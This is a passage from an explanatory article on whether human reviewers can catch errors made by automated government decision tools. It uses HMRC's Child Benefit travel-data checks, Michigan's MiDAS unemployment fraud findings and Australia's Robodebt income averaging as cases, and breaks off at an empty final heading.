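# Automated decisions in public services when reviewers lack time or authority

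## What a reviewer of automated decisions does, and what the job requires

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, how much home care a disabled person gets, which victims of violence need police protection and whom to investigate for fraud. An *automated decision tool* is software that makes or recommends such a decision, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. Agencies usually say that their staff can catch the tools' errors. The *reviewer* is the official whose job is to do this by checking a tool's output before it takes effect or soon after.

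Policymakers rarely cite evidence that human review works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they were based on the assumption that people can check algorithms effectively, while most of the research suggested otherwise. How well reviewers can check decisions depends a good deal on their working conditions: how many cases arrive in a day, what the screen shows about each one, whether the computer will accept a correction, and what a manager says afterwards.

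### Why agencies automate

Child Benefit, which the British government pays to people raising children, illustrates the problem agencies face. About 6.9 million families receive it, at a yearly cost of £13.3 billion, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that runs the benefit, may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday, so a parent who moves abroad without telling anyone can go on collecting for years. HMRC estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending. Staff cannot check millions of files by hand, and asking every family to prove its entitlement again would burden many honest people. Comparing claims with travel records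 narrows the search, and HMRC expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent on this.

Consistency is another attraction of automation, since two caseworkers can reach different answers on the same facts. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists faster and more uniform decisions among the benefits of automation, along with criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. Green, though a critic, cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately and consistently than public servants did. Recanati's *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (2024) accepts that automation could relieve overstretched caseworkers and bring benefits to more people.

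Amos Toh, a Human Rights Watch researcher, questioned the stated motives in the Columbia Journalism Review's *When automation in government services fails* (2023), saying that "efficiency" is often a euphemism for cuts to social security. But even a well-meant tool can make more errors than a caseworker who misunderstands a rule and gets some cases wrong, because software with the same misunderstanding built in quickly gets every such case wrong.

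### One claim, from data match to appeal

A hypothetical mother in Leeds receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit for two children, at 2026–27 rates. She books a flight to Spain, but falls ill and stays at home. The process described next is the one HMRC ran in autumn 2025, according to the National Audit Office.

It begins with a data match, in which analysts compare a list of claimants with airline passenger records to find people who seem to have left the country for a long time. Airlines send these records before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one. The records include the mother's outbound flight but no return flight, so the match produces a *flag*, which is how the tool marks a case as suspect, high-risk or ineligible. Hers is a *wrong flag*, or false positive, meaning a flag on a person who is in fact entitled, innocent or low-risk.

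Staff then remove cases that should go no further, such as claimants who have died, government employees posted abroad and families already under enquiry. She fits none of these descriptions, so HMRC opens an enquiry, suspends her payments and writes to her. The suspension sets the *default action*, which is what happens to the person if no reviewer acts. Her payments stay stopped until an official restarts them, and every four weeks she waits costs her £179.80.

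Agencies can instead keep paying while staff check a flag. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) tells state agencies to keep paying a person already found eligible until staff have verified the match, heard the claimant and made an official determination. In March 2026, HMRC began giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. The same wrong flag would then cause the mother some paperwork and worry, but she would lose no income as long as somebody read her reply in time.

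The letter gives her notice and a month to respond. HMRC asks for four kinds of evidence: return tickets, a letter from the school, bank statements and a summary of her medical records from her doctor. She has no return tickets because she never travelled. A reviewer reads what she sends and restarts the payments, requests more evidence or ends the claim. If she does not answer, HMRC ends the claim, even if the letter went to an old address.

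If the reviewer believes her and restarts the payments, that is an *override*, in which a reviewer replaces the tool's output with a different decision. The *override rate* is the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers change. If the reviewer does not believe her, she can bring an *appeal*, a challenge by the affected person after the decision, heard by either the agency itself or an outside tribunal. In Britain she must first request a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at the case again. Green objects to relying on appeals because people must seek a remedy after the harm has happened, and many have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so.

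### Tools that decide and tools that recommend

The travel match only picked out people for staff to look into. Other tools go further. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies, distinguishes systems that make a decision from systems that recommend one to an official or help to collect the facts. Australian software that cancelled jobseekers' income support made the decisions itself. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, it did so without any consideration of the jobseeker's circumstances, and the Ombudsman reported on the cancellations in August 2025.

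When a tool recommends a decision, the person who formally makes it may have little influence on the outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from England. From 2017, police in Durham used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation".

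Reviewers who often agree with a machine may be right to do so, but they may also be showing *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Green cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

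Sometimes reviewers use hardly any judgement that the bias could affect. In *nominal review*, an agency records a human sign-off, but nobody really checks the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, in which a manager reads the applications that the software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though a human clicked the button each time.

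How a tool reaches its output also affects what a reviewer can do with it. A fixed-rule system follows steps written in advance. Toh gave the Columbia Journalism Review an example from Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit. The software, which used no machine learning, added up the wages that arrived within each monthly assessment period. When two monthly pay packets arrived in the same period, the claimant's benefit dropped sharply. A reviewer could have found the fault by checking the pay dates, but finding it would have helped the claimant only if the reviewer had the power to depart from the rule.

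A learned model uses patterns in past cases to estimate, for example, the chance that officials will remove a child from home within two years. When the estimate is wrong, there may be no single faulty step to find. It can be sound for families of a certain kind but badly wrong for the family under review, and the reviewer will discover this only by knowing something the model did not take into account.

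### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they can change what happens ("causal power"), know enough about the system and the situation ("epistemic access"), are in a fit state to act on that knowledge, and want to do the job properly.

The most obvious requirement is time. A few minutes may be enough to confirm that two names match, but not to read a bundle of bank statements. The ICO's *Human review* therefore calls for manageable caseloads. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further by calling for a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review.

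Reviewers also need the facts of the case and the reasons for the flag. A reason such as "no return flight on record since March" gives them something to ask about, while the label "high risk" gives them nothing to check. The EDPS wants staff to see the reasoning behind each decision in plain language, with a score for how confident the system is. Reviewers also need some facts from outside the tool, because if they look only at the data behind the flag, they will tend to repeat its mistake. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor told states that when a match suggests a claimant was working, staff must contact the claimant and not just the employer.

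Reviewers need to know the benefit rules and how their particular tool goes wrong. The EDPS recommends training on known failures and periodic tests in which staff decide cases without the tool. This seems sensible, since people lose skills they no longer practise. Expertise does not eliminate automation bias, though. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

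A reviewer also needs the power to override a decision, both legally and technically. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, explains in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) that a statute typically treats an automated decision as the decision of a nominated person, often a minister or the head of a department. This settles who is responsible, but that person may never see the case. Somebody closer to it needs legal authority to substitute a different decision, and the 2026 version of the note discusses provisions of that kind. The software must also allow the change. An official with legal authority can do little if the record has no field for a correction, or if the next data transfer overwrites the correction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether staff have the authority and skill to intervene from whether an intervention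 is feasible given the effort, delay and cost.

Finally, reviewers must be able to override the system without suffering for it. The EDPS notes that staff may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. Officials are more exposed when they lift the flag on a real fraudster, which is a visible mistake of their own, than when they follow the system and leave a wrong flag in place. The EDPS checklist also includes authority to halt the whole system without reprisal when staff suspect a general fault. Without that authority, they may have to correct the same error hundreds of times.

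### A formula for the errors that remain

A little arithmetic helps to keep noticing an error apart from being able to fix it. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer detects a wrong flag, and *a* the chance that a detected error gets corrected before it does harm. Then:

wrong outcomes left = wrong flags × (1 − *d* × *a*)

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 400 people. If reviewers notice half of these errors (*d* = 0.5) and correct 90% of the ones they notice in time (*a* = 0.9), they correct 180 and 220 remain. If the reviewers cannot change anything, *a* = 0 and all 400 remain, no matter how many they notice.

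Time, reasons and skill mostly raise *d*. Authority, workable software, freedom from penalty and a less harmful default action mostly raise *a*. For example, if payments stop on the day a case is flagged, the first missed payment may come before any reviewer has opened the file, and *a* is zero for that harm. If payments continue for another month, the same reviewers working at the same speed could prevent most of it.

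The formula is an aid to understanding, not a measured law. In a real office, *d* and *a* vary from case to case and affect each other. For example, a reviewer who can never change the result has little reason to look closely. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly lifted one in ten of the 600 correct flags, 60 ineligible claims would continue. Such mistakes are a real possibility. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

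An agency cannot infer *d* from the override rate either. In the example the rate is 18%, assuming that reviewers lift no correct flags. A rate close to zero could mean that the tool is nearly always right, or that review is nominal. An agency can find out which by planting test cases with known errors and counting how many its staff notice. Both the ICO and the EDPS suggest similar exercises. A very high rate is a different problem. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent correction to avoid harm should not be in use at all.

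### When the service breaks down

A count of wrong decisions leaves out the harm people suffer before a decision is corrected. If the mother in Leeds gets her benefit back after ten weeks, the agency can record a correct decision and may even repay the £449.50, but she will still have had to feed two children without that money.

People phone when their income stops. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC handled one call about its travel-data enquiries in the week beginning 28 July 2025 and 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. Much of the rise came from the growing number of enquiries, but calls also grew relative to open enquiries, from 4% in a week in mid-September to 19% in early November. These figures cover only the calls HMRC handled, so they do not show how many people gave up waiting.

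If the agency moves reviewers to the phones to answer those calls, the evidence piles up unread. Claimants who hear nothing call again. Claims the agency wrongly ended come back as appeals, which usually take more work than a proper check at the start, and a backlog of appeals leaves people without money they will eventually win. Staff might also leave. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links a reviewer's influence over the system to the sense that the work is meaningful, and an official who spends the day defending decisions that nobody in the office can change has neither. When experienced reviewers go, they take their knowledge of how the tool fails with them, and the agency has to train replacements while the queue grows.

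## Michigan: unemployment fraud findings made without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, an unemployed worker in Michigan could receive a fraud finding, owe the state a five-figure sum and lose a tax refund before any official had looked at the case. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make these findings. The state wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). An agency spokeswoman told Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, that the system's purpose was to find fraud to free up resources for people who qualified for benefits.

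### From a wage record to a seized refund

Five claimants later sued agency officials and contractors. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as following fixed rules, which the agency called "logic trees". The system first looked for mismatches between the wages employers had reported and the benefits people had claimed.

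Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them to break the total down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally across all 13 weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in a separate ruling. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averaging similar to this "income spreading". Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500, or $500 a week when spread over the quarter. The worker then appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in each of the eight weeks without work.

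When a claim was flagged, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used the post. If no answer came in time, the rules treated this as proof that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant denied any intent to deceive. The software could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. The questionnaire did not give the facts behind the suspicion or warn claimants that failing to answer would count against them.

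MiDAS usually made its finding at night and then generated two notices with the same title and form number. The notices gave the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid the claimant, but not its reason for thinking the claimant had lied. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for repayment with a penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, it intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

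Many people had good reason not to answer. MiDAS examined cases going back as far as 2007, Government Technology reported, so the people accused had often stopped claiming long before and no longer logged in to their online accounts. One of them was Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013. The agency posted its finding to Broe's account in July 2014, added penalties and interest that brought the debt to more than $8,000, and intercepted Broe's tax refunds the following May, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency sent paper letters to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, at an old address, and several came back marked undeliverable. It still collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds.

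### One claimant's debt in numbers

Khadija Cole drew benefits from March to June 2014. In February 2015 MiDAS sent Cole an online questionnaire about unreported wages, and two weeks later, having received no reply, it made a finding of fraud. The agency's notice put Cole's earnings at exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June. Few people's pay is so regular, and Cole offered the figure as evidence of income spreading. The debt followed from it:

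overpaid benefits: 13 weeks × $362 = $4,706

penalty at four times that amount: $18,824

total before interest: $23,530

(The court's opinion gives the total as $24,530, but the two parts add up to $1,000 less.) State law set the penalty at four times the overpayment for overpayments of $500 or more, so four-fifths of the debt depended on the finding that Cole had acted deliberately. Cole testified to never having seen the questionnaire or the finding, and to learning of the debt from a posted statement in the summer of 2016. Cole filed for bankruptcy that October and later signed a court settlement admitting fraud, so the case does not prove that the fraud flag was wrong. Still, the identical weekly figures suggest that the agency did not know what Cole had earned in any particular week.

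### What staff could do

Officials could carry out nearly every step themselves. The file listed the name of the official who did the work, or "batch" if MiDAS did it. But officials who decided a case used the same logic trees, so they too had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

An employee's name in the file was also weak evidence that a person had decided the case. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in some handwritten answers from 2012 and opened the fraud cases, and "batch" closed them about four hours later. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the court noticed that "batch" had moved it through the last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

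CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that managed the project, had advised the agency to use MiDAS only to recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Under this plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it. CSG also recommended income spreading. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the result too punitive, though that hesitation might have protected some innocent people.

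Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had unsuccessfully advised against the fraud rules, according to a 2021 ruling in the *Cahoo* case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop a collection, according to the same ruling. When people phoned to dispute the finding itself, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

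Staff also had a backlog of older work. In September 2014 CSG reported that tasks left over from older cases took up 33% of the agency's workload, and it expected the backlog to continue. Phone service remained poor for years. A state audit of 311,186 calls from 2018 and 2019 still found failings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure is an error rate of 93%. It comes from a state review, requested and made public by U.S. Representative Sander Levin, of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 2021 *Cahoo* ruling mentions the 93% only as the claimants' allegation.

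The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is lower and covers more cases. It separates findings made by the computer alone from those in which the computer started the case and then referred it to an investigator. An interim announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave partial results for cases with "some level of staff involvement".

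| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but the penalty, which was usually much larger, was wrong. Some reversals also reflect missing evidence more than proven innocence, because the agency dropped findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do.

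The gap between 85% and 44% does not reliably measure the benefit of human review, because the agency did not divide the cases at random and investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. The review also covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so it left out flagged claimants whom investigators had cleared.

The published percentages could mean that investigators caught most of the wrong flags or that they caught none. If the flags sent to investigators were as weak as the rest, roughly 85 in every 100 were wrong. Investigators would then have had to clear 73 of those 85 people to end up with 44% wrong among the findings they confirmed, leaving 12 wrong findings and 15 correct ones. If only 44 in 100 flags were wrong to begin with, investigators could have cleared nobody and produced the same result.

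The agency reversed more than two in five of the investigators' cases, so involving staff did not guarantee a sound finding. Wage averaging may explain why. In the interim figures, 72% of those reversed findings had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. An official who carefully averaged wages this way would have made the same mistake as the software. To avoid it, the official needed weekly pay records and permission to drop the case if the employer would not provide them.

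### Appeals and the end of automatic findings

The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that went through appeals, about 7% of the total, and 62,784 that did not. The state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings survived in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This is the source of a 92% "error rate" that people sometimes confuse with the 93%. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency had given people inadequate notice of the accusations in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

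A prompt appeal did not always prevent collection. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested through the agency's website before the deadline. The agency forwarded the protest to the hearings service, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the matter still unresolved, the agency intercepted Bauserman's tax refund. It did not declare its findings void until the end of September, after considering the information Bauserman had sent. The appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 that April, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

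According to the 2021 *Cahoo* ruling, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The feature had been running for nearly two years. The following month, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud determinations and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut the allegations. Moffett-Massey replied that staff had searched the federal rules for countless hours and found no such limit. In November, the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal rules.

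### The lawsuits

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015 on behalf of himself and others. The agency argued that the claims came too late and that state unemployment law already offered other remedies. An appeals court agreed in 2017 that the claims were too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived Bauserman's and Broe's claims in 2019. In July 2022 it held by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of their constitutional rights. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages in this case under an older one. The court was deciding whether the claims could proceed, so it assumed the allegations were true and did not rule on the facts.

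The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024, more than eight years after the suit began, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds after its own review.

In the federal case, CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. They called automatic adjudication a "myth" and said that the agency alone was responsible for the rules. The district court said in 2020 that it made little difference who had applied the logic trees, since the trees compelled the same result, and it allowed the claims against both companies to continue.

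Moffett-Massey and Geskey won immunity on appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The Sixth Circuit found that no earlier case had clearly established that the procedures were unlawful in these circumstances. The four remaining claimants had already stopped drawing benefits when MiDAS accused them. The agency had sent them notices and offered them appeals, and it took their money only months or years later. The judges did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution. Claims against the two companies were still pending then.

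### The rules and the new system

When the agency settled another federal suit in early 2017, it agreed to keep several changes it had already made. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and would not collect while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

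The legislature also barred the agency, under the Michigan Employment Security Act, from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. For benefit years starting from May 2017, the *Michigan Compiled Laws* also require the agency to hold weekly wage information from the employer before it can find fraud over unreported earnings. The penalty for a first offence now equals the overpayment, so Cole's total of $23,530 would be $9,412.

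Since July 17, 2026, the agency has had to check whether a claimant qualifies for certain waivers, including one for the agency's own clerical errors, before it starts to recover an overpayment. These rules require a person to review a flagged case before a penalty is imposed, and they give that person better evidence. They don't set a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload.

MiDAS stayed in use long after its automatic fraud findings ended. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later state audit found that faulty programming had made penalties too low in about half of cases and that the agency might have missed $840 million as a result. The state signed a contract with Deloitte for a replacement in April 2023 and expected it to be fully working in 2025. The new system, MiUI, opened to claimants on November 9, 2026, after a week in which nobody could file online. The agency's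 director, Jason Palmer, told CBS News that people who had missed a filing because of the shutdown would face no penalty. He said some might still get a notice saying they were late, and that staff would work through those notices.

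## Australia's Robodebt: welfare debts calculated without human checking

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients to repay benefits, often when they owed nothing. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used the same shortcut as Michigan's income spreading, but its software divided up to a year's pay among fortnights instead of a quarter's pay among weeks. The government used this *income averaging* in place of evidence of what people had earned while on benefit.

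The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, designed and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits law. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on both departments in July 2023. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

### Twenty thousand reviews a year

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, employers report wages to the tax office, and DHS had compared the two for years before Robodebt. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. According to the commission's overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted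 the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records before DHS decided whether to raise a debt.

Before Robodebt, officers seldom averaged a person's pay, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that it had been steady. The New Daily (2023) reported that Tenille Collins, a DHS official, told the commission that staff had then made more checks with employers before sending notices.

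Under Robodebt, officers no longer read the file, spoke to the recipient or contacted the employer. DHS sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not reply, or sent evidence that DHS did not accept, the software averaged the employer's figure across fortnights and calculated a debt. DHS could add a 10% penalty. The same thing happened to people who went online and confirmed the employer's total. Nobody had warned them that the software would spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

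The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who were badly placed to meet it. Unlike officers, they had no legal power to demand records from employers. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

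DHS planned 866,857 of these reviews for the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, about 14 times as many per year as before. The government expected them to produce gross savings of $1.1 billion, most of the $1.7 billion it forecast from a wider package of measures. It later added more years to the scheme, and the public policy scholar Don Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, puts the eventual goal at $4.77 billion.

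The forecast depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. The forecast also assumed that the unreviewed files contained a lot of undetected debt. The commission thought this unlikely, because officers had already picked out the worst 20,000 or so files each year.

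### A year's pay in equal parts

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. The employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
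| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared pay | None, as no benefit was due | $13,000 in total |

The recipient truthfully declared no earnings while on benefit, and now appears to have hidden $13,000. To see what debt might follow, take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce it by $450:

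apparent overpayment: 13 × $450 = $5,850

10% penalty: $585

total: $6,435

The true overpayment is zero. Averaging also understates the person's pay in the working half of the year, but this doesn't cancel the error because they received no benefit in those fortnights. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it gives the wrong one for people whose work starts and stops, who are the most likely to need unemployment benefits.

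DHS had evidence of this before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. A summary of the commission's report by the Attorney-General's Department, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released, gives this figure but not the size of the differences. In mid-2015 DHS tested the new process on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than it had assumed in its budget. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge, advised that a draft brief on the results would not go to the head of the department.

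The online system began full operation in September 2016. DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

The two sides argued over a misleading statistic. About 80% of the letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But a debt did not show that the letter had been right, because people could end up with one simply by not replying. After DHS revised the process in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. That suggests the earlier 80% included many people who owed nothing, although DHS had changed several parts of the process at once.

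### What staff noticed

DHS ran a manual version of the scheme from July 2015 while it built the online one, so some officers saw the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process could not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 Taylor raised this with a supervisor and the compliance help desk, and then with an assistant director and a director.

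In January 2017 Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS, to raise concerns. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them. Campbell had assured staff in an email the same day that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts, which was false. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that other public servants told the commission they had felt silenced, and that some left the public service.

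Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than DHS had intended. She testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets called for more reviews, according to The New Daily (2022). Moynihan adds that the government judged the scheme by gross savings, not accuracy. An officer who spent two days obtaining payslips and then found no debt would have completed one review and recorded no savings.

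The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring people back. It hired many staff on short contracts to handle enquiries, and from 2018 it used workers from labour-hire companies, because the government did not want to add permanent public servants. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell, testified about difficulties in introducing the labour-hire workers. Recipients could now speak to somebody, but that person was not necessarily doing the job compliance officers had done before. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, DHS still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

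### Legal advice and tribunal losses

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Before the proposal reached Cabinet in March, officials removed any mention of averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the government never sought the legislation.

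In January 2017, when newspapers were running many stories about false debts, DSS obtained a second opinion from one of its in-house lawyers. This one accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. DSS at first gave only the new advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had begun an investigation. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for more, DSS sent the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

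In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted the report against their critics for the next two years. In 2019 the Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in a draft follow-up report, but removed it after Leon objected.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set debts aside because an average alone did not prove what a person had earned. In one decision, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal concluded that averaging was unlawful. DHS could have sought an appeal to a higher level of the tribunal to settle the point, but it complied with each order and kept averaging other recipients' incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. Terry Carney, who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, writes in *The Automated Welfare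 State* (2023) that such appeals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid the bill, never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft. The practice ended only after two court cases. When the recipient Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second case in June.

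In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, wrote that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled Amato's case in November, and the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

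### Repayments and findings against officials

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. That count may include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything.

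In November 2020 the government settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at $1.2 billion and Moynihan at $1.8 billion, probably because they counted cancelled debts differently. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

Money could not repair all of the harm. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths.

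Two bodies then examined individual officials. The APSC, which oversees the federal public service, received 16 referrals. Its inquiry found that Campbell, Leon and ten unnamed officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, according to SBS.

The second inquiry concerned six people whom the Royal Commission had referred in a sealed chapter. In March 2026 investigators found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. They referred nobody to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not have admitted key statements from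 the investigation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. It said agencies should tell people in plain language when they use automation and how it works, give them a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also wanted managers to consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond when staff report problems.

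None of the recommendations limits caseloads or sets a minimum time for a review. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, says the government accepted 56 of them, fully or in principle. It is still unclear whether the government has followed them, especially in aged care, where assessors cannot change the funding level that a tool produces.

### Would more reviewers have helped?

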